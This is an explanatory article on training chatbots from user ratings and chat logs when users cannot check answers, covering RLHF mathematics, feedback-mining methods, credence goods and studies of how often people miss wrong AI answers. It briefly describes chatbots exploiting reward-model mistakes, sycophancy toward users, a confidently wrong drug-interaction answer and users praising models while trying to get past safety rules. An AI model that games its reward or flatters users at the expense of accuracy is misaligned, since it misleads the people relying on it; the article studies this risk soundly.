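# Training AI on ratings from users who cannot check the answers

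## How do users' ratings and chats become a training signal?

Companies that run chatbots train them partly on deployment feedback, which is the ratings, follow-up messages and other behaviour of real users that a company collects while a model is in use. This feedback is cheap to collect, plentiful and tied to real needs. But people often ask a chatbot something because they do not know the answer, so many of them cannot tell whether the reply is right.

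A user on warfarin, a blood thinner, might ask a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe for a sore back. The chatbot replies, in a clear and friendly way, that the two are safe together at normal doses. This is wrong, because the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding, but the user doesn't know that, finds the answer helpful and clicks the thumbs up. If no harm is visible over the next two days, nothing will prompt the user to correct the rating. A favourable rating of a wrong answer is a false approval. A checker is a rater who can tell whether the answer to a particular question is right, so a pharmacist would be a checker for this question but may not be for one about tax.

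When a user rates a response, the company may also use the conversation around it. Under OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down lets the company train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* provides for storing the whole related conversation for up to five years and lists model training as a possible use. Both policies describe what the companies may do, not what they do with each rating. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that some applications train on their users' preferences, while others use them only to compare models.

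### From a judgment to a score

The standard way to train on such judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers train a reward model to predict how people would judge an answer, then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Companies have added a great deal to the method since, but its logic is easiest to see in this version.

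OpenAI first had contractors write good answers to about 13,000 prompts and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. Then, for each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked four to nine answers from best to worst. Each ranking yields 6 to 36 pairs of a better and a worse answer.

Next came the reward model, a language model altered to output a single number $r(x,y)$ for a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$. The Bradley-Terry formula, an old model of paired comparisons, links those numbers to the judgments:

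$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average of $-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$, where $y_w$ is the winner and $y_l$ the loser. The gap between two scores then estimates the log odds that a rater prefers one answer to the other. If three raters in four prefer the first, the gap should settle near $\log 3$, or about 1.1. Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt does not change the loss, so only the gap is meaningful, and no particular score marks an answer as true. Lambert likewise notes that the chosen answer in the data is only the better of those shown, and all of them may be wrong.

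A thumb comes without a second answer to compare. The natural loss for it is the log-loss. Write $z=1$ for a thumbs up and $z=0$ for a thumbs down, and let $s(x,y)$ be the score:

$$\text{loss} = -\big[z\log\sigma(s(x,y)) + (1-z)\log(1-\sigma(s(x,y)))\big]$$

Here $\sigma(s)$ estimates the approval rate, the share of raters who judge the answer favourably. If 80 of 100 ratings of the warfarin answer are thumbs up, the loss is lowest at $\sigma(s)=0.8$, which puts the score at $\log 4$, or about 1.4. Whether those 80 people knew any pharmacology does not enter the formula. Nor do people who saw the answer and rated nothing: strictly, the estimate is for those who chose to rate. (Some methods, such as Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, or KTO, skip the separate reward model and train the chatbot on single up-or-down labels directly.)

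In the last step the chatbot writes fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the chatbot so as to raise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]$$

where $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the chatbot gives answer $y$, and $\pi_0$ is the same probability before this stage began. The second term, known as a KL penalty, charges the chatbot for drifting away from its starting point, and $\beta$ sets the price. Ouyang and colleagues added it because a chatbot that chases the score too hard ends up exploiting the reward model's mistakes. It keeps the chatbot close to the old model, whether or not the old model was right about warfarin.

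No person judges the answers in this last step, and the 31,000 prompts that OpenAI used for it had no human labels. The reward model extrapolates from the human judgments it was trained on. One thumbs up on a reassuring answer has little effect, but a few thousand can raise the score of confident reassurance about medicines in general, including combinations that nobody has rated.

### Paid annotators and users

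About 40 contractors supplied the judgments for InstructGPT. OpenAI screened them, gave them written instructions for each task and answered their questions in a shared chat room. They had to work out what the person who wrote each prompt wanted, and to weigh truthfulness and possible harm. They agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. When they labeled training data, the instructions prioritized helpfulness to the user, and OpenAI didn't ask them to rank truthfulness and harmlessness above it until the final evaluations.

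Lambert describes a small contract for preference data as costing around $500,000 and running for about six weeks, with long instruction documents full of corner cases. The buyer gets control over what raters are supposed to judge, but not necessarily raters who can check the answers. OpenAI screened raters for sensitivity to the preferences of different groups and for skill at spotting harmful output, and someone can pass that test without knowing how ibuprofen affects a patient on warfarin.

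The truthfulness results are consistent with this. Ouyang and colleagues found made-up information in 21% of InstructGPT's outputs, against 41% of GPT-3's, on tasks such as summarization, where the answer should contain only information from a supplied text. A contractor can check a summary against that text, but has no supplied text for checking an answer to the warfarin question.

Users rate responses without guidelines. They click because they are grateful, annoyed or amused, or because they want something. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that the prompts that led to praise in two large sets of chat logs were slightly more toxic than average. Reading conversations by hand, they found users praising the model for not refusing improper requests. In one set, many of the praised exchanges were attempts to get the model to ignore its safety rules.

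One advantage of users as raters is that they know what they meant to ask. Ouyang and colleagues concede that their contractors, who had mostly not written the prompts, could misread the intention behind them. Lambert, however, reports a question inspired by John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also rate the answers. The worry is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Developers who rely on deployment feedback mostly have no choice, because the person who wrote the prompt is nearly always the rater.

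Explicit feedback is a deliberate rating, given as a thumbs up or down, a written comment or a choice between two answers shown side by side. Implicit feedback is approval or disapproval that a developer infers from a user's behaviour, such as copying the answer or complaining in the next message. Liu and colleagues sort follow-up messages into praise and four kinds of complaint: rephrasing the request, saying that the answer is wrong, saying that it is wrong and explaining how to fix it, and asking for something that was missing.

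### Turning chat logs into training data

Chat logs can supply training pairs even when no user has clicked a rating. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024; final version at ACL 2026) drew on WildChat, a collection of a million ChatGPT conversations from users who got free access in exchange for sharing their logs. GPT-4 checked each user message in the 148,715 conversations with more than one turn for nine signs of satisfaction and nine of dissatisfaction. About 12.8% of the conversations contained at least one sign. When a user was dissatisfied, the answer that caused it became the rejected answer in a pair. GPT-4 then summarised what the user seemed to want and wrote a new answer to match, which became the preferred one. This produced 20,281 pairs.

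Shi and colleagues trained three small open models on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO). This method keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but replaces a reward model's scores with the chatbot's own log-probabilities, relative to a frozen copy of itself. One of the models, Phi 3, went from a 24.3% to a 34.9% win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which GPT-4 compares answers. Users account for only part of that gain, because training on a control set that involved no users, for which GPT-4 both wrote and picked the answers, raised Phi 3's win rate to 32.5%. The benchmark also measures which answers GPT-4 prefers, not whether they are factually correct.

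The labels for satisfaction include "Gratitude", "Learning" (the user finds the information new or useful) and "Compliance" (the user follows the advice). If the warfarin user had typed "thanks, I'll take one now", the message would have fit at least two of them. The labels for dissatisfaction include "Factual Error", but it applies only when the user points out the error. In a sample that people labelled by hand, it made up 18.55% of the signs of dissatisfaction, while requests for revision made up half. GPT-4 caught only 48.4% of the dissatisfaction that the human annotators found, so some faults that users did notice will be missing from the data.

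*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), from Meta and Johns Hopkins University, proposes Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction, which has two variants. In the first, the model treats the user's follow-up message as an instruction and rewrites its unsatisfactory answer accordingly. DPO then trains the model to prefer the rewrite to the original, given a short profile of the user drawn from earlier chats. The second variant doesn't require a complaint from the user. The model writes 64 answers to a request, a reward model scores them using the user's profile, and the best and worst become the pair for DPO. In a study with ten human judges, both variants beat the model without this training in over 70% of comparisons.

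Users' messages can be paired with new answers and filtered before they are used for training. Jin and colleagues wanted to avoid training on ChatGPT's text, so they kept only the user messages from WildChat and had a Llama model fill in the answers. A user's complaint about ChatGPT's answer is therefore attached to a Llama answer the user never saw. They also dropped any rewrite that an existing reward model scored below the original, along with other pairs that looked poor. With this filtering, the first variant gained 23.4 points on their user-based evaluation, compared with 2.5 without it. But a reward model that gives high scores to fluent reassurance could in principle cause the filter to remove a correction that a pharmacist would have wanted to keep.

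It is unclear how much feedback chat logs contain. Jin and colleagues classed 26.5% of the user messages in WildChat's multi-turn conversations as renewed attempts with feedback and 1.25% as praise. Shi and colleagues found dissatisfaction in about 4% of utterances from the same collection, and *WildReward* (2026) puts negative feedback at 17% of follow-ups. The denominators differ somewhat, but most of the spread probably comes from how each group defined feedback. One of Jin and colleagues' examples of a renewed attempt is a user who asks what hoods signify in an imaginary world and then asks how its social classes see them, which could just as well be ordinary curiosity.

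All these methods depend on the user noticing a problem. The warfarin user has no complaint, so there is nothing to rewrite and no losing answer to pair with a better one. The strongest-looking evidence that follow-ups can teach a model to be correct comes from simulated users who found the first error every time. Jin and colleagues took 10,000 faulty solutions to mathematics problems in which human annotators had already marked each step as right or wrong. The simulated user read off the first bad step and only flagged it, with remarks such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error". They report that training on this feedback raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. They call the simulation realistic, and the wording may be, but the experiment measures the value of feedback from users who can check every answer.

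Results with real complaints are more mixed. Liu and colleagues trained two small models on answers that a stronger model wrote using users' complaints, and compared them with models trained on answers it wrote from scratch. Using the complaints helped in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench, a set of short questions, and made no real difference in the fourth. It hurt in all four on WildBench, which has longer and harder tasks. Training with KTO on approval and disapproval alone left one of the models, Vicuna, below its starting score on WildBench.

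A newer method, described by Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), needs no rewriting. It compares the probability that a model gives each word of its answer before and after seeing the user's reply. If the reply is "I said YES or NO only", the words of a rambling answer become less probable, and training makes the model less likely to produce them. After a thank-you, the probabilities should fall little, if at all.

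### Who rates, and what a rating measures

Data of this kind can suffer from selection bias and measurement error. Selection bias arises when the people or answers in the data differ systematically from those one wants to know about. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their data set has too many complaints and too few contented users, because dissatisfied users speak up more often. Measurement error arises when a rating does not record what the developer thinks it records, no matter who gives the rating. The warfarin user's thumbs-up accurately records that the user was pleased, but treating it as a sign that the answer is correct introduces measurement error.

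The second problem had already appeared among paid labelers. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) warned that when the same workforce supplies the training labels and the final evaluation, a good result shows only that the model fits those people's judgments, not that the judgments capture what anyone cares about.

The two faults can occur separately. If everyone who asked about warfarin and ibuprofen rated the answer, there would be no selection bias, and the reward model could learn the exact approval rate among people who ask. That rate might still be 80% for an answer that puts them at risk. If pharmacists did all the rating but saw only the answers that users had complained about, every rating would be sound, but the pharmacists would never see the answer that pleased its readers.

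## Who asks, who rates, and which conversations reach training?

How much a developer can learn from deployment feedback about whether answers are correct depends on what users ask, how much they know about the subject, which of them leave feedback, and whose conversations the developer is allowed to use.

### When the asker can judge an answer

Some answers are easy to judge at once. Someone who wants a politer version of an email can read it and tell whether it is politer, and someone who asks for a script to rename files can run it. Other answers take time to judge. Users can't judge a bread recipe until they have baked the loaf, or advice on fixing a dripping tap until they have seen whether the tap stays dry. Someone who asks for a diagnosis or a legal opinion may never find out whether it was right without paying an expert.

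Economists sort goods in a similar way. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, trace the scheme to Phillip Nelson, who distinguished search goods from experience goods. Buyers can judge search goods, such as clothes, by inspecting them, but can judge experience goods, such as wine, only by consuming them. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, which buyers may be unable to judge even afterwards. Car repairs and medical treatment are the usual examples, and Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, include legal and financial services.

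| When can the asker judge? | Type of good | Examples | What an immediate thumbs up reflects |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | Search | Tone of a letter, code that runs | Whether the answer did the job |
| Later | Experience | Recipe, household repair | Whether the answer looks promising |
| Never cheaply | Credence | Diagnosis, legal opinion | Whether the answer is convincing |

The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons sit directly under the answer, and most people who use them probably do so before they have baked anything. Unless they come back later, they rate a recipe without having tested it, just as they would a diagnosis. Follow-up messages are more likely to reflect how the recipe turned out, since a cook whose dough is too wet has a reason to return to the conversation.

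Users may also be able to check only part of an answer. A tenant can judge the tone of a letter to a landlord but may not be able to check the statute it cites. A programmer can see that code runs and still miss a security hole.

Whether a user can check an answer depends as much on the user as on the question. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, point out that a customer who can make the diagnosis, such as a patient with medical training, may face no credence problem. They cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. We would expect this gap if surgeons recommend fewer unnecessary operations to people who can question them, though doctors' families may also differ from other people in other ways.

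Dulleck and colleagues note that economists use "credence good" in two senses. In the first, buyers don't know what they need but notice how well what they got works. In the second, buyers know what they want but can't tell whether they got it, as with organic food or tuna caught without harming dolphins. "What should I take for my back?" is a question of the first kind, because the user will notice if the pain persists. "Is ibuprofen safe with warfarin?" is closer to the second, because the user wants a true answer and can't tell whether they got one.

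Even users who notice results will catch only some mistakes. A garage customer sees only whether the car works. Dulleck and Kerschbamer observe that if it does, the customer cannot tell a suitable repair from an excessive one, such as a new engine where an adjustment would have done. Chatbot advice can also do too little or too much. Someone tired from a busy month who follows a chatbot's advice to give up gluten may well feel better two weeks later and credit the diet. If they then rate the advice, they will rate it highly.

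Dulleck and colleagues ran a market experiment with 936 participants. In some versions, customers could recognise a seller who had served them before and keep track of how that seller had treated them. This had little effect on how efficiently the market worked, but requiring sellers to solve the customer's problem had a large effect.

The comparison with chatbots has a limit, though. The sellers in these models know what the customer needs and can profit by lying about it. When a chatbot gives wrong advice about warfarin, both the user and the company may be unaware of the error, and the company's main evidence about the advice may be that users liked it.

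### What people ask chatbots

The most detailed figures on this come from OpenAI. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to classify a sample of messages from consumer accounts up to July 2025. Practical guidance and writing each made up about 28% of messages, and seeking information made up 21%. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to more than 70% in about a year.

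The same project sorted messages by what the user wanted. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that 49% were "asking" (requests for information or advice), 40% were "doing" (requests for a piece of work, such as a text or a program), and 11% were "expressing" (neither).

The categories "asking" and "doing" correspond only loosely to answers users cannot check and answers they can. Asking includes many questions that a user could settle by looking at a map. It also includes much of the tutoring and teaching that made up about 10% of all messages, where the user is a learner and will often miss a subtle mistake. Within doing, more than half of the writing requests involved editing, critiquing or translating text that the user had supplied. Users can check edits to their own text against what they meant to say, but those who request a translation into Japanese often can't read it.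 Programming, where failures are often obvious, made up only about 4% of messages.

More recent data show the same broad pattern. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (August 2026) reports that ChatGPT has more than a billion users. On individual accounts, people were more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for "doing" at work as outside it, and "asking" was still the largest category outside work. Making and analysing images and other media was the fastest-growing use. It accounted for 7.8% of messages, still less than guidance, writing or information.

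Claude's users do more work with it, though casual use has grown. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) shows that personal use of Claude.ai rose from 35% to 42% of conversations between November 2025 and February 2026, while coursework fell from 19% to 12%. This was partly because many students were on winter break and partly because new, more casual users had joined. Coding was also moving out of the chat product, which removed some of the conversations in which users can most easily test the result.

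Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) broke usage down by hour. According to a summary by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (Xinzhiyuan), *Anthropic最新报告摸透全球打工人* (2026), personal use accounted for about 35% of usage on weekdays and close to 50% at weekends, when people turned more to medical questions, investment advice and emotional support. On 14 April, the day before US tax returns were due, conversations about tax were at eight times their daily average for May. Medical, investment and tax advice are standard examples of credence goods, and most people don't work in these fields.

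None of these surveys sorts messages by whether the user could check the answer, so they can't show what share are credence questions. They do strongly suggest that the share isn't small.

### How much users know

In a Microsoft Research project, *Speaking the Right Language*, Palta, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2025) tried to measure users' knowledge directly. They started with 677,801 Bing Copilot conversations from June 2024, all with at least two turns from each side. They kept those mainly in English, sampled from ten fields where expertise seemed relevant, and ended up with 25,033. Creative writing and programming made up about half of these. The ten fields included biology, with 994 conversations, but had no separate category for health or law.

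GPT-4-Turbo then rated the user and Copilot on the same five-step scale, basing each rating only on that participant's own messages.

| Level | Users | Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | 63.9% | 17.3% |
| Beginner | 12.6% | 3.7% |
| Intermediate | 16.7% | 1.7% |
| Proficient | 5.2% | 34.9% |
| Expert | 1.6% | 42.4% |

In 80.1% of conversations, the user ranked below Copilot. GPT-4-Turbo also estimated, from Copilot's side of the conversation, how much Copilot assumed the user knew. Copilot assumed more knowledge than the user's own messages suggested in 57.4% of cases, and less in only 4.2%. Assuming too much knowledge probably made its answers harder to check.

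Palta and colleagues also used a model to estimate user satisfaction from the conversation, on a scale from −100 to 100. Users at every level tended to be more satisfied when Copilot came across as proficient or expert. When the user was even one level above Copilot, average satisfaction was negative, and it fell further as the gap widened. The gap had almost no correlation with satisfaction on simple tasks, such as recalling or understanding something (−0.04), and a stronger one on complex tasks, such as analysing or creating (−0.29).

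This fits the idea that people who know more find more to object to, but doesn't establish it, because GPT-4-Turbo judged Copilot's "expertise" from how its text reads. GPT-4-Turbo was told to consider whether the facts were accurate, but a fluent, technical and wrong paragraph about blood thinners could easily pass as expert. Satisfaction may also have dropped because knowledgeable users found the answers too basic. The differences in expertise accounted for only about 11% of the variation in satisfaction, and the data can't show whether they caused it.

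The figure of 63.9% novices is also uncertain. GPT-4-Turbo judged expertise only from the user's words, and its instructions described a novice as someone whose questions may be vague or general. A busy pharmacist who types "warfarin ibuprofen ok?" would probably look like a novice. To test the labels, three of the researchers rated 150 conversations by hand, but they found five levels too hard to tell apart and used three. On that coarser scale, they agreed with the model at least 70% of the time. This check gives little support for separating novices from beginners, so it's safer to say that about three quarters of users came across as one or the other.

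Single-question chats and conversations in other languages are missing. Palta and colleagues got a similar spread of labels from 6,400 WildChat conversations, which is some evidence that the result isn't peculiar to Copilot, though the same classifier would make the same errors on both datasets.

More importantly, expertise differs from the ability to check an answer. A novice can check whether a spreadsheet formula adds up a column, while a cardiologist may have to look up a citation to tell whether a chatbot invented it. Across the ten fields, average satisfaction was negative only in mathematics and logic, at −11, compared with 18 in biology and 17 in business and finance. This may be because Copilot was worse at mathematics in 2024, but it may also be because a student with an answer key or a calculator can see when an answer is wrong.

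### Who leaves feedback

Most chatbot users give no feedback. On one Meta product, only about 0.1% of responses received a reaction, and *WildReward* classed 82% of follow-up messages as neutral and 1% as positive. Liu and colleagues hand-labelled every user turn after the first in 109 conversations and also found praise rare and complaints common, especially late in a conversation. Their conversations came from WildChat and from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection from Chatbot Arena, where people go to compare models.

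Praise meant different things in WildChat and LMSYS. Liu and colleagues scored the prompts that came before praise for qualities such as specificity and complexity. In WildChat, these prompts were better than average, which suggests that users were thanking the model for good answers to demanding requests. In LMSYS, they were the worst of all, and users often praised the model to keep it going while they tried to get past its safety rules. A developer who trained on both collections would treat "great, continue" as the same signal in each.

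Complaints were not mainly about refusals. Models refused in fewer than 3% of the responses Liu and colleagues sampled, and the rate was about the same whether the user then praised, complained or did neither. But these larger comparisons relied on GPT-4o-mini to find the feedback. When the researchers tested it on full conversations they had labelled themselves, it found only 36% of the turns that contained feedback, and 39% of the turns it flagged contained none.

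It's also unclear how well either collection represents ordinary users. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) warns that public chat collections lean towards casual use. Palta and colleagues think WildChat attracted developers and others in IT because its chatbot was hosted on a site for machine learning. Both could be right if many visitors were technical people trying out a free chatbot.

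The design of the interface also affects the feedback users give. *Constraining Participation* (2024) surveyed ChatGPT users who had submitted feedback, analyzed the interface, and concluded that its features encourage quick, frequent comments on performance and discourage discussion among users. Thumbs up and thumbs down buttons also give users no way to record "I liked this but have no idea whether it's true". The warfarin user who feels that way will either click thumbs up or click nothing.

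The most suggestive evidence on how users rate different kinds of request comes from ChatGPT. Belshaw's *Asking, Doing, or Expressing?* quotes Chatterji and colleagues as finding that asking messages scored higher than the rest, both in users' own ratings and in a model's judgments of satisfaction. Solveo's *How People Actually Use ChatGPT?* reports that good interactions outnumbered bad ones by more than four to one overall in July 2025. The ratio was above seven for self-expression, 2.7 for technical help, and 1.7 for multimedia.

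Failures in technical help and multimedia are often easy to see, such as a program that crashes or a picture of a hand with six fingers. So users seem to complain most where they can check most easily. But ChatGPT may also have been worse at pictures than at answering questions, and there's less to get wrong in a chat about someone's feelings. Separating these explanations would take an independent measure of how often the answers were correct in each category. The satisfaction measure is also unreliable. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT* reports that human annotators who applied it to the same messages reached a kappa of only 0.13, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

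### Whose conversations a company may use

A company needs the right to use this feedback before it can train a model on it. Under their 2025 terms, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could train on chats from personal accounts unless the user opted out, but by default they did not train on data from business plans or from the paid APIs that other companies use to build the models into their own software. Meta's terms let it train on what people shared with Meta AI, the assistant inside WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook, where most users are private individuals.

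Feedback buttons complicate this division. At OpenAI, using them overrides a personal user's opt-out. Anthropic's 2025 terms for business customers made an exception for feedback that customers chose to send, so a thumbs down from a hospital's account could have reached training. A pharmacist's typed objection on the same account, without a rating, would have stayed out.

OpenAI's usage statistics have similar boundaries. They leave out people who have opted out of training or who give their age as under 18 (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), updated in October, also excludes business accounts and the coding tool Codex, and OpenAI cautions that the data probably underrepresent business and technical use. These exclusions are a serious gap for a study of the economy, but they are almost an advantage for working out which chats can reach training, because the remaining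 chats are roughly the pool that OpenAI may draw on by default.

Leaving out business accounts probably removes many conversations in which the user can check the answer. For example, a hospital pharmacist might have a business account at work and a personal one at home. At work the pharmacist asks about drug interactions and can spot a bad answer. At home the same person asks about a mortgage or a noise in the car. Training data from personal accounts will include the home questions but not the work questions, whose answers the pharmacist can check. The loss may matter less for programming, since a developer can run code against tests without asking anyone's opinion.

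But some people on consumer plans can check the answers they get. Many professionals use personal accounts for work, and Chatterji and colleagues found that work use was more common among educated people in well-paid professional jobs. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) lists health-related documentation among the fastest-growing workplace tasks on consumer plans, and the people who write such documents can often tell when one is wrong. Consumer users also include researchers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) describes an analysis of 207,049 research sessions by consumer users. About a third of the sessions in Claude were for data analysis, as were nearly half of those in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

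People who ask about their own work know the setting, the constraints and often roughly what the answer should look like, which helps them notice mistakes. But a biologist who asks Claude to choose a statistical test may be asking because they don't know statistics well, and so may not be able to tell whether the choice is right.

Experts may also leave more feedback than others. They have more to correct, and in the Copilot data the more expert users wrote more per conversation, which gives a developer more text to search for complaints. The important quantity is their rating propensity, the probability that a given user will rate an answer they are shown.

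A rough calculation gives a sense of how large the difference would have to be. Suppose that the 6.8% of Copilot users labelled proficient or expert are the only checkers, that 10% of checkers would approve of a particular wrong answer, and that 80% of everyone else would. If checkers are $k$ times as likely as others to leave a rating, the approval rate among the ratings is

$$\frac{0.068k\times0.1+0.932\times0.8}{0.068k+0.932}$$

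If checkers and everyone else are equally likely to rate ($k=1$), this comes to 75%, hardly lower than with no checkers at all. At $k=5$ it is 61%. Checkers would have to rate about ten times as often as everyone else for half the ratings of the wrong answer to be unfavourable, or about twenty times as often if business accounts took half of the checkers out of the data.

The real numbers will vary a great deal by subject. Far more than 6.8% of the people asking about Python may be able to test the answer. People asking about warfarin are mostly patients and their relatives, so the share could be lower.

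## How often do people notice that an answer is wrong?

If most users can't check a chatbot's answers, they will probably approve of wrong ones nearly as often as right ones. Researchers have tested this by showing people answers that the researchers knew to be right or wrong.

For *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) recruited 301 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each participant read 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. Some groups got multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark that runs from high-school to professional level, with answers from GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2. Others got trivia questions with answers from a version of GPT-4o. The researchers picked questions on which the models'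 confidence varied widely, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time, probably much less often than on everyday questions.

One way to score the participants' estimates is to pick a right answer and a wrong answer at random and see how often the right one got the higher estimate. Guessing would score 50%. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 59% to 60%, while confidence estimates that the researchers calculated from the models' answer probabilities scored 75% to 78%. So the probabilities contained a good deal of information about the models' errors that readers could not get from the explanations.

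On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answer after seeing the model's, and 82% of the time they chose the same one. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time, so they would have done slightly better by always choosing the model's answer.

The models were right in about half of the cases. People overruled them 18% of the time, and the model was wrong in 61% of those cases, so as a rough estimate, people accepted about 78% of the wrong answers and 86% of the right ones. When they overruled a wrong answer, they found the right one a little over half the time, which is better than the one-third expected from picking at random among the other three options.

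### Medical and legal advice

The gap was about as small for medical advice. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 questions from HealthTap, a site where doctors answer patients' questions, and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians rated the accuracy of GPT-3's answers. Then 96 members of the public each judged ten answers without knowing who had written them.

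| Source of the answer | Judged valid | Trustworthiness (1–5) | Would follow the advice (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| GPT-3, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |

The 87% is probably not an exact measure of false approval. An answer generally counted as low accuracy if most of the physicians answered "maybe" or "no" when asked whether it was accurate, so the low-accuracy group includes doubtful answers as well as plainly wrong ones. The physicians also knew they were judging AI output, which may have made them harsher. When six other physicians rated AI and doctors' answers without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy, whereas physicians who knew the source rated the AI answers much lower.

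Still, the public might understandably miss these errors. One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no and explained that the usual cause is a collapsed lung and the usual treatment is a drain between the ribs. GPT-3 wrote that the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to, which sounds suitably cautious to someone who has never heard of the condition. Participants also said they understood GPT-3's answers better than the doctors', whether or not the answers were accurate.

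In *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024), Schneiders and colleagues measured how willing people in the UK were to act on legal advice. Participants received 18 questions on traffic, planning and property law, with answers from either GPT-4o or a lawyer. The 50 participants who did not know the source rated their willingness to act at an average of 7.23 out of 9 for GPT-4o's advice and 6.74 for the lawyers'. A second experiment with 78 people gave a similar result. Among people who knew the source, the difference was small and not significant.

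The researchers did not score the advice for correctness, so these numbers don't measure how many errors people missed. But the answers sometimes conflicted. One question came from someone whose council had rejected the colour and material of a planned fence. GPT-4o advised complying. The lawyer wrote that a fence within the height limits needs no planning permission, and that the rules do not restrict its colour or material unless, for example, the property is in a conservation area. A homeowner would need to know some planning law to choose between the two answers.

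People sometimes trust AI too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the American public with West Point cadets on an identification task with AI advice. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. But these participants had made their own identification before they saw the AI's, whereas someone who asks whether ibuprofen is safe with warfarin usually has no answer of their own.

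### What knowledge adds

Non-experts can be good at noticing wrong answers when they have recently studied the subject. In *How do physics students evaluate artificial intelligence responses on comprehension questions?* (2023), Dahlkemper and colleagues had 97 students at the University of Göttingen rate answers to three questions about mechanics. For each question, the students saw three ChatGPT answers and a correct solution written by the researchers, all labelled as ChatGPT's work. On the easiest question, which most had seen as an exercise a few weeks earlier, they rated the correct solution 4.03 out of 5 for accuracy and the three ChatGPT answers about 2.1 on average.

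The hardest question asked why scraps of paper in a stirred glass of water gather in the middle of the bottom. Friction slows the water near the bottom, which sets up a flow towards the centre. One ChatGPT answer instead gave the cause as a "buoyancy effect" and a natural balancing of currents. The students rated its language as highly as the correct solution's, and the gap in rated accuracy was smaller than for any other ChatGPT answer. On the two easier questions, students who expected to do well in an exam distinguished more sharply between good and bad answers. On this one, their expectations made almost no difference, perhaps because few of them knew enough to judge the answers. The correct answer was always among those the students rated, an advantage that chatbot users rarely have.

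Programmers have a further advantage because they can run code. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023), Kabir and colleagues had 12 programmers compare ChatGPT's answers with human answers from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site. The programmers rated the human answers as more correct and preferred them 65% of the time. But they missed 39% of the wrong answers, even though every participant had tested code from at least one answer. Of the ChatGPT answers they preferred, 77% were wrong. They were most likely to miss errors that took longer to check, such as those that required reading documentation.

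Six of the 12 people blamed missed errors on their own lack of expertise. The researchers found no significant link between expertise in a topic and missing errors in it, but with so few people, they could easily have failed to detect one.

Specialists also seem to want different things from an answer than lay people do. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) wrote 25 prompts about diet and 25 about mental health. For each prompt, raters chose the better of two answers, one from GPT-4o and one from GPT-3.5. The raters were ten dietitians, ten clinical psychologists and ten lay people per field. GPT-4 also judged the same pairs of answers.

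| Who agreed with GPT-4's choice? | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Lay people | 80% | 80% |
| Specialists | 64% | 60% |

Random choices would agree 50% of the time. The specialists agreed with one another 75% of the time in dietetics and 72% in mental health, so inconsistency among them doesn't fully explain their lower agreement with GPT-4. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 resembles lay people because its developers trained it largely on lay people's preferences. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it.

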